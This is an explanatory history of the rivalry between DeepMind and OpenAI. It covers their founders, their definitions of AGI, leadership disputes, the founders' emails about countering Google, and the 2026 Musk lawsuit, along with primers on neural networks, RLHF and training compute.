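# The rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI, and how it shaped frontier AI

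## The two laboratories from 2010 to 2026

The artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory DeepMind opened in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI opened in San Francisco at the end of 2015, and its founders did not want Google to develop human-level AI alone. Both laboratories said their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and they competed for the people and money they needed to build it.

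Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind. Hassabis, its chief executive, was a former chess prodigy who had designed computer games and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg, a New Zealander, had worked on the mathematical definition of intelligence. Suleyman came from charity work and consulting. Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, an entry in the British company register, shows that a solicitor in Cambridge became the first director on 23 September 2010 and that Hassabis replaced him that December. The first accounts, DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012), still use the company's original placeholder name, Friars 2022 Limited. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) recalled that many people considered general AI far-fetched science fiction when DeepMind began.

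The company stayed independent for a little over three years. On 24 January 2014 all three founders resigned as directors, and a lawyer from Google's California headquarters joined the board. Google confirmed the purchase the following Monday, the news agency AFP reported in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Google did not disclose the price, which press reports put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The resignations concerned only the company's legal board, and Hassabis went on running the laboratory for another twelve years.

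OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its founding statement of 11 December (OpenAI, 2015) named as co-chairs Sam Altman, who ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. The research director was Ilya Sutskever, whom Fortune (2015) described as a former Google research scientist. Seven other engineers and scientists completed the founding team. Donors committed $1 billion, although the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

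By 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up the for-profit company in 2019, and Microsoft put $13 billion into it between then and 2023. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case with no ruling on whether the accusation was true.

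### Google Brain and DeepMind

From 2014 to 2023 Google had two separate AI research groups, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California, which many accounts confuse. Google Brain, a deep-learning group, started in 2011 as a project of Google X, the company's experimental lab, and later moved into Google's research division. The Next Web names the engineer Jeff Dean as one of Google Brain's co-founders. Each group had its own leaders and research programme.

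Credit often goes to the wrong group as a result. DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Researchers at Google Brain and Google Research introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and DeepMind had no part in it. Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, also came from Brain, although Musk, at least, was worried mainly about DeepMind. The journalist Parmy Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that Google's purchase of DeepMind was one of Musk's reasons for starting OpenAI.

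The split ended on 20 April 2023, when Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged the two groups under Hassabis as Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Strictly, "DeepMind" on its own refers to the London laboratory before the merger.

Hassabis led the merged unit until August 2026, when he handed daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a colleague of 13 years, and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, where Hassabis wrote that AGI now felt "close at hand".

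### What they were trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to take on nearly any task, unlike a pocket calculator, which only does arithmetic. Fortune (2021) gave the example of a single system that could compose a symphony, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and streamline a factory.

The two laboratories defined AGI somewhat differently. OpenAI's Charter of 2018 describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) attributes the difference to the basis of comparison, which is paid work for OpenAI and thinking for Google DeepMind. A system that answered almost any question as well as an expert, but needed a person to set up and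 supervise every job, could meet Google DeepMind's definition but would fail OpenAI's because it would not be autonomous. Two organisations could therefore both say that they wanted to build AGI first and still disagree about whether anyone had done it. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

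Both laboratories relied on neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after one further small adjustment. A photo app that finds every picture of the family dog uses such a network. Engineers trained it with many labelled photographs rather than writing rules for what a dog looks like. They measured how wrong each guess was and shifted the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, its guesses became accurate. This method is called "deep learning" when the network has many layers.

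A neural network's **parameters** are the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.

**Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and error, much as a puppy learns to sit when sitting earns it a biscuit. The system, called an agent, receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action, such as moving the joystick left. It then receives a number called the reward, such as the points scored. Training adjusts the network so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely. DeepMind made its early reputation with this method, mostly on games, which have a built-in score that can serve as the reward.

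Most tasks have no score that can be used to train an agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Anyone can recognise when the robot has done this well, but it is hard to write a formula for it. The researchers instead showed people two video clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The general technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard step in making chatbots helpful.

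A **large language model** is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A phone keyboard does a modest version of this when it suggests "you" after "thank". Good prediction can require keeping track of who is friends with whom. For example, one test item that Brown and colleagues used says that Alice is friends with Bob and is going to visit her friend, and the model has to fill in the friend's name. They found that GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few typed examples, with no change to its parameters, which is a large part of why one model could do so many jobs.

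Language models read text in **tokens**. A common short word is usually one token, and a longer word may be split into several, roughly like "un-believ-able". Brown and colleagues assembled about 500 billion tokens and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, drawing more heavily on the sources they trusted. The training run went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the much larger collection of ordinary web pages. An average young American child hears about 6 million words a year, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). Even allowing for tokens being shorter than words, that child would need tens of thousands of years to hear as much language as GPT-3 was trained on.

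**Compute** is the amount of calculation that all this takes. Brown and colleagues explained how to estimate it. To make a prediction, the model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards brings the total to three times that, or six. For GPT-3 the sum is

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

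A laptop performing a trillion operations a second would need about 10,000 years to train the model. OpenAI used a large cluster of specialised chips that Microsoft provided. By the same formula, a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, needs a hundred times the compute.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2010 | DeepMind begins in London under Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman |
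| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others announce OpenAI |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers publish a joint paper on learning from human preferences |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
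| July 2019 | Microsoft makes its first investment in OpenAI |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| November 2020 | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, wins an international contest by a wide margin |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns as chief executive within days |
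| December 2023 | Google announces Gemini, the merged unit's family of general-purpose models |
| May 2026 | Musk loses his case against OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Hassabis gives up daily management of Google DeepMind |

### What kind of rivalry it was

The laboratories competed for researchers, money and scientific prestige, and to build AGI first. After ChatGPT they also competed for customers. Very little of this rivalry involved direct quarrels between the two chief executives. Olson built her 2024 history, *Supremacy*, around Altman and Hassabis, yet the Publishers Weekly reviewer found surprisingly little direct conflict between them. The exception was a tense dinner in 2020 at which Hassabis accused Altman of helping bad actors by releasing GPT-3. The widely publicized 2026 trial set OpenAI against one of its founders, and Google was not a party.

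A race is a narrower kind of rivalry, in which each side acts sooner or less carefully than it otherwise would because it expects the other to get there first. Two laboratories can compete for scientists and public attention for years without either one cutting a test short or bringing a launch forward, so evidence that DeepMind and OpenAI competed does not by itself show that they raced.

The two laboratories also had much in common. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind before he co-founded OpenAI. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg of DeepMind. The sixth author, Tom Brown, gave only a personal email address. Three years later Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei had led the research. GPT-3 was a transformer, so OpenAI had built its best-known model of the time on a design that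 Google's researchers had published.

People kept moving after that. Suleyman now runs AI at Microsoft, OpenAI's long-time backer, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Amodei and Brown left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, which came to compete with both laboratories. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported two more departures from Google. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

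## What Hassabis and Altman wanted, and how each led

### The two missions

In August 2010, a few weeks before DeepMind became a registered company, Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about ways to build AGI. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis paused just before saying the term, apparently startled to hear himself announce such an aim in public. That year he told investors that DeepMind would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He later told a Stanford audience that the investors were confused, "but we really meant it" (McDowell 2026).

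Hassabis used "solving intelligence" to mean building general-purpose learning machines, rather than separate programs for tasks such as chess and translation. "Everything else" mostly meant science. He told Fortune that DeepMind wanted to be the first company to build AGI and to apply it mainly to scientific problems. A later version of the mission, which the Francis Crick Institute used to introduce one of his lectures, included science explicitly: solve intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity".

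Hassabis described his motive as curiosity about nature to Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography *The Infinity Machine* came out in 2026. The Chip Letter's review of the book, *The Infinity Man*, quotes him calling himself "first and foremost a scientist" and the deep mystery of the universe "my religion, kind of". He wanted a single concentrated effort. He compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and told an audience that it had more than 100 research scientists with doctorates, IBTimes UK reported. Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought one project with no serious competitor offered the best chance of safe AI, and that he sometimes imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build it. Hassabis said that AGI should eventually be a gift to the world and that humanity should run it, but admitted that he did not know which institutions could do that.

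In two blog posts published in 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The posts are his best-known early writing on AI, and a LessWrong user later reproduced them in full in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. Altman argued that a machine could be dangerous without any malice. A program tries to maximise some measure of success, most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and people are using resources that the machine could take. He compared this to washing our hands, which kills bacteria although we bear them no ill will. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

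Altman proposed regulation as a remedy. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, software that improved itself would need a person's approval at every round, and groups that complied would get research funding. He thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, but that a great deal would depend on the first such system.

In an email to Musk on 24 June 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman proposed a laboratory whose mission would be to create the first general AI "and use it for individual empowerment". He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", and added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

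"Individual empowerment" meant that AI should make people more capable and be free to everyone, as Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that December in an interview quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*. He feared the alternative of one entity "a million times more powerful than any human". OpenAI likewise wrote in its founding statement that AI should be spread as widely and evenly as possible. The safety argument is that a balance of power, in which nobody's AI is too far ahead, would prevent any one owner from dominating everyone else. It fails if a single copy in the wrong hands can do enormous damage. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made that objection with a fable in which every household receives instructions for a cheap atomic bomb, so that no country can monopolise the weapon, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

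Altman's own plan also distributed control less widely than its slogan implied. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious how to do that, five people would decide, and Altman proposed himself and Musk as two of them. He had also been preparing a public letter on regulation, which he now suggested holding back until the laboratory was under way.

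Hassabis's and Altman's missions overlapped a good deal. Both men wanted to be first, talked about safety from the start, and said the benefits should go to humanity. They also shared the idea of a concentrated effort. A month before the June email, Altman had asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

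Hassabis and Altman differed mainly over who would use AGI once it existed. Hassabis planned for scientists to use it to find, for example, a cancer treatment, which the public would then receive. Altman planned to give the public AGI itself, which some people would use to look for treatments. The distinction is not absolute, since DeepMind gave away its protein-structure program AlphaFold. But it helps explain why Altman's plan led towards a product anyone could use, and why Hassabis could work for years without one.

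OpenAI has kept the general idea. In its reply to Musk's lawsuit, it wrote that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that this includes both building safe AGI and helping to spread the benefits. Altman used the words "individual empowerment" again in April 2026, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

### Why build it at all?

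Hassabis came to doubt that Altman's stated purpose was the real one. Mallaby visited him at the end of April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. In the Chinese edition's account of that visit, *OpenAI和微軟開坦克車直接侵門踏戶 DeepMind CEO轟奧特曼*, Hassabis says that anyone trying to build AGI must answer why they are doing it. He says his own reason is the pursuit of science, and that some people have clearly come for something else. Elsewhere in Mallaby's biography, Hassabis says Altman "seems like he's doing it for power".

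These are the words of a competitor whose lab had just fallen behind, and the reviewer at The Chip Letter suspected that Mallaby had grown a little too close to his subject. Parmy Olson was more even-handed. She told the podcast Keen On America that Altman wanted more power and influence and that Hassabis was driven partly by prestige. She also thought that both had large humanitarian ideals. Hassabis talked about curing disease and fixing the climate, and Altman talked about making everyone richer.

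Still, Altman's own colleagues had asked much the same question in 2017. Brockman and Sutskever told him in an email that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They wrote that his stated reasons kept changing, and asked how the job connected to his "political goals". The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes the exchange, which came out through Musk's lawsuit.

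Money doesn't obviously explain Altman's motives. He testified that he held only an indirect stake in OpenAI, through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer pointed to Altman's other investments, including about a third of Helion, a nuclear-energy company due to supply electricity to OpenAI's data centres. Altman says he wants nobody to have too much power. In the April 2026 post, he compared AGI to Tolkien's ring of power and said the only solution he could think of was to share the technology widely, so that no one has the ring. He also wrote that he was proud of having refused Musk sole control of OpenAI.

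Hassabis identified with Ender Wiggin, the boy commander in the novel *Ender's Game*, as well as with Newton and Einstein. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of his biography, argues that being Ender is a full-time job and that Hassabis is making a mistake by trying to be Einstein as well. A scientist can follow a question wherever it leads, but someone who wants to be the pivotal person when AGI arrives also has to care about money, control and timing. The reviewer sees the sale to Google as a choice in favor of science, because it freed Hassabis from fundraising and took away much of his control.

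### How they ran their laboratories

Hassabis reached master standard at chess at 13, helped program the best-selling game *Theme Park* at 17, and later ran his own games studio. He met Legg while both were at University College London. The two of them and Suleyman discussed their plans at a nearby Italian restaurant because they felt unable to talk about AGI on university premises, Legg told Olson. They started a company because no university would have paid for the computers they needed.

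DeepMind kept many of the habits of a university. Olson told Keen On America that researchers with doctorates were the stars there and got time with Hassabis that other staff did not. Hassabis tended to be in an office or a meeting, and people went through managers to reach him. He told his engineers that one measure of success would be two or three Nobel Prizes within ten years. That is an unusual target for a company, and it favours a few landmark discoveries over a steady flow of products. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 and called it a "lifelong dream" in Perrigo's *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (2025).

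This way of working had drawbacks. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence". The LessWrong reviewer connects that attitude with DeepMind's slowness, around 2019, to see how much could be gained simply by making models bigger. Reuters (2025) interviewed more than 30 people about Hassabis and reported that he still faced criticism for being too concerned with theory. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, described the same trait as a strength, saying Hassabis would always have the most ambitious view of how to solve something.

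Altman came from Y Combinator, which gives young companies money and advice in return for shares, and he planned to build OpenAI partly with Y Combinator's resources. In the June 2015 email, he proposed housing the new laboratory in an unused building in Mountain View and starting with a team of seven to ten. Researchers would get a competitive salary and Y Combinator equity, so their financial upside would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. He also wanted Musk's public support, which would help with recruiting even if Musk had no time to give.

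In *Battle to Win the AI Race*, an extract from her book, Olson reports former employees' recollections that Altman spent about 30 per cent of his time recruiting. One remembered an interview that was an hour's walk around San Francisco. Altman sat with his laptop in the open-plan office, and anyone could message him. Many of his staff were engineers, hackers and former start-up founders. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a 2026 book on the AI chiefs by the journalist Kevin Roose, who considers Altman's great gift to be selling. Altman works out what someone wants and gives it to them, or appears to. This helped him raise enormous sums. He also considered unusual ways to raise money, and at one point suggested selling a new cryptocurrency, an idea Musk dismissed as a massive loss of credibility.

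The contrast between Hassabis the scientist and Altman the salesman is partly hindsight. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with about two dozen researchers, trying to repeat DeepMind's success with games. Altman has also defended slow research in terms Hassabis could have used. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) reported his testimony that Musk had done "huge damage" to OpenAI's culture by ranking its engineers and scientists, because researchers need psychological safety and long stretches of time to pursue an idea.

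### Deciding whether a chatbot is ready

Suppose a laboratory has a chatbot that is right 19 times out of 20 and sounds just as confident when it is wrong. One answer in a million is dangerous, and nobody knows yet what triggers it. Should the laboratory release the chatbot to the public?

A leader with Hassabis's priorities would probably keep the chatbot inside the laboratory. If 500 testers each ask ten questions a day, they get 5,000 answers, about 250 of them false, and the researchers can study every one. The laboratory also publishes a paper on its safety methods so that other developers can copy them. DeepMind did roughly this with its chatbot Sparrow, and according to Mallaby, Hassabis thought it set the industry a good example. Roose writes that Hassabis had expected AI to stay in a laboratory governed by scientists and world leaders until it had solved some big problems. A drawback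 of testing internally is that, at 5,000 answers a day, the testers would wait 200 days on average to see a failure that occurs once in a million answers.

A leader with Altman's priorities would put the chatbot on a web page and label it unfinished. With a million users asking ten questions a day, the dangerous answer turns up about ten times daily, so the laboratory learns about it almost at once. It also learns what people want to use the chatbot for, which no test team can tell it. But the public now receives those ten dangerous answers each day, along with half a million ordinary false ones. Altman's launch message for ChatGPT fits this pattern. He called the chatbot an "early demo" with many limitations and "very much a research release" in the message, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

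If another company is about to release a similar model, holding back protects the public much less, and the cautious laboratory also loses users. Altman certainly took competitors into account. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on people's own computers, and to do it before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He may also have wanted to give such a model away to empower individuals, but the reasons he gave in that passage are about competitors.

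Both men's real decisions were messier than the example. OpenAI had shelved its chatbot that autumn because its staff were unimpressed, and revived it only after the alternatives failed to catch on internally. Google had commercial reasons to keep chatbots from the public, so DeepMind's caution does not fully explain why they were held back.

### Complaints about the leaders, and their replies

The most serious testimony about Altman's leadership came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a video deposition played at the trial in May 2026. She said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon,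 then the general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's (Ratnam, 2026, *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*). She also said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another.

Her wider complaint was that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reports that she blamed this habit for "chaos" at the company. Bloomberg instead reports that she blamed Musk for chaos, which is hard to reconcile with her quoted words about "Sam".

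Murati now runs a competing company, but she backed Altman's return after the board dismissed him in 2023, and she described her objections as "very much around management". Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other. He later regretted his part in the dismissal.

Altman rejected the general charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He denied creating a "toxic culture of lying" or trying to deceive the board, but acknowledged misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust. None of these reports of his testimony includes an answer about the safety-board episode. He had conceded more a month earlier, in the statement covered by TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’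 New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He called himself conflict-averse, said this had caused OpenAI great pain, admitted handling the conflict with the board badly, and apologised to people he had hurt. OpenAI argued that Musk had brought the case to damage a competitor.

DeepMind's best-documented management trouble concerned Suleyman. Staff accused him of bullying, and DeepMind hired an outside lawyer to investigate. In 2019 he lost his management role and went on leave. Google then made him a vice president in California. Olson, who reported the story for the Wall Street Journal, called this a moral failing by Google. Suleyman had also been one of DeepMind's great assets, and people told Olson that twenty minutes with him had convinced them they had to join.

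The charges against Hassabis came mainly from OpenAI's founders and concerned his intentions. Musk wrote to Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Mallaby, he also called Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI board member, tried to arrange a dinner between Altman and Hassabis. Altman resisted, arguing that Hassabis was uncooperative and seemed unconcerned about the risk of AI destroying humanity. The claim that he was unconcerned is difficult to believe, since he had asked Google for an ethics board as part of DeepMind's sale.

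Nando de Freitas, who had reported directly to Hassabis, responded in November 2024, after the emails became public. In a post that The Decoder quotes, he called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". He wrote that DeepMind's people were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do some good with it. He said they had opened their laboratories to visitors, "especially Elon", and that the visitors had abused that openness. De Freitas was defending his old colleagues, but by then he worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, so he had no obvious commercial reason to take DeepMind's side. His account is compatible with Olson's description of DeepMind as very secretive in its early years, because a company can tell the public almost nothing and still show an investor like Musk around.

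## The argument for founding a rival to Google

In 2015, Altman and Musk both argued that the world needed a second AI laboratory so that Google, which already owned DeepMind, would not control AGI alone. This was their main reason for starting OpenAI. The argument's weakness is that anyone can make it about whichever laboratory is ahead, as Musk later did.

### Altman's email of 25 May 2015

Altman proposed the idea to Musk in a short email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. He asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that many of the top 50 or so people in the field would join. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably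 worth a conversation".

Altman's case needs five premises, and he wrote down only some of them.

| Premise | What Altman wrote |
|---|---|
| Nobody can stop people from developing AI | He stated this, with the hedge "almost definitely" |
| Whoever builds AGI first will gain great power | He left this out, but without it the order of arrival would hardly matter |
| Google, which owns DeepMind, will probably be first | He treated Google as the one to beat and did not mention DeepMind |
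| Sole control by Google would be bad | He implied this and gave no reason |
| A second laboratory can get there first and would do better | He proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world, and assumed that it could win |

Altman also left out some alternatives. Musk had invested in DeepMind and knew Hassabis, so he and Altman could have tried to influence that laboratory from the inside. They could also have campaigned for regulation without building anything. Altman mentioned regulation only to say that the new project would obey and "aggressively support" it.

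In the June email, Altman named Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook as the people who would join him and Musk in deciding how to use the technology. In October, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous. He and Musk would be its first two members.

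In May 2015 Altman wanted the new laboratory to win. Within a year the founders were also making an argument that only required OpenAI to stay close enough to Google to act as a check on it. In March 2016 Brockman, preparing answers for a magazine's fact checker, wrote that if many AI systems had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". In April Musk wrote that no one company or person should control AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

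### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk supplied the reason for distrusting Google that Altman's email left out, which came from his arguments with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once a close friend. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as summarised by Fortune (2023), the two men argued at Musk's birthday celebration in 2013 over whether AI could replace humans. Shortly afterwards, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google, saying "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," but Hassabis went ahead with the sale.

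According to The New York Times (2023), the birthday party took place in the Napa Valley in 2015, and Page described a future in which people merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence compete, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the story again at the trial (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

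The date of the quarrel affects how much it can explain. Musk testified that a conversation with Page had inspired him to start OpenAI. A quarrel in 2013 would fit that testimony and would also explain why Musk tried to stop the sale of DeepMind. But Musk's birthday is 28 June, so a quarrel at his 2015 party would have come about a month after Altman's email, and probably after Musk had agreed to the plan. In that case it could have hardened his views but not started the project. The two men may well have argued more than once, since Musk says he used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI safety late into the night.

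This is mainly Musk's account, and it suited his case in court, where he presented himself as having founded OpenAI for the public good. The New York Times spoke to two guests from the party, so Musk was not the only possible source. Even if Page said exactly what Musk remembers, Page was speculating at a party about the distant future. His remarks are a reason to worry about his values, but they are weak evidence of what Google would have done with AGI.

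### The fear of DeepMind, 2015 to 2018

By the time OpenAI opened, Musk worried more about Hassabis than about Page. In November 2015 he suggested naming the laboratory "Freemind" because it conveyed "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman replied that the name had the right spirit, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

Brockman testified in May 2026 that he had gone to a dinner about AI with Altman and Musk, and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* also quotes Brockman calling Musk "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis. As a defendant, Brockman stood to gain from making Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own emails support his account.

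On 19 February 2016 Musk told his co-founders that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He wrote that it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Three days later, when Brockman asked how much OpenAI should pay its staff, Musk told him to go higher or "get whipped by Deepmind", and complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that year, which The Verge quotes, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis had been "extremely alarming". He wrote that DeepMind was playing in the Super Bowl and OpenAI in the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play on a miniature football field.

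That December, Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI was not on course to catch up. He thought making it a nonprofit might have been the wrong move because people felt less urgency. He was now considering giving up the nonprofit structure to keep pace with Google, though a year earlier that structure had been the reason to trust OpenAI more than Google.

In July 2017 Musk also worried about China, which he said would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project, but left the date of the last step open.

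Musk lost confidence in OpenAI the following winter. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's leaders the same day and told them they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla to fund it. Musk agreed, but wrote in an email that OpenAI later published that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, though not zero.

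Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, wanted him to act against Hassabis directly. In February 2018, around the time Musk left the board, she texted him that there was a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She called slowing him down the only "nonnegotiable net good action" she could see, and insisted that she was not a malicious person. Musk answered that he doubted he could do it "in a meaningful way". Neither said in the published messages what slowing Hassabis down would involve.

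That November Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight. He would try through Tesla, which he thought had at least a "dark horse chance to keep Google honest". On 26 December he wrote to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was 0%, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". The name was blacked out in earlier releases of the email but appears in Tech Emails, an index of the exhibits.

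People often quote Musk's 0% estimate without its condition, which was that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". Microsoft first invested seven months later and had put in $13 billion by 2023, or roughly $3 billion a year. OpenAI's later success therefore doesn't prove him wrong, because the company got much of the money he said it needed.

### Was AI unstoppable, and was Google sure to be first?

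Altman's email contains no evidence that AI was unstoppable, and his own guess about staffing suggests otherwise. If a serious project needed many of the top 50 people, progress in 2015 depended on a small group of researchers, and governments or the researchers themselves might have been able to slow it. A new laboratory made AI harder to stop because it gave those researchers another employer and investors another place to put their money.

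The best defense of founding OpenAI is that holding back would have achieved very little. Sutskever argued in July 2017 that the neural network, the simplest old idea in AI, had been right all along and had only lacked fast enough computers. If so, anyone with enough chips could eventually build AGI, and Google had many. But even if nobody could stop AGI, it could still be delayed, and Altman did not ask whether a delay would be worth having.

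Musk had stronger grounds for treating Google as the favourite. He testified that it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (Associated Press, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). Fortune (2023) also judged that buying DeepMind had made Google the company most likely to develop AGI. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 at Facebook's laboratory. These were a competitor's guesses, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have doubted that Google was far ahead.

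OpenAI, not Google, released ChatGPT, so Google's advantages did not guarantee that it would lead, at least once it had a well-funded rival. It is much harder to know what Google would have done without that rival.

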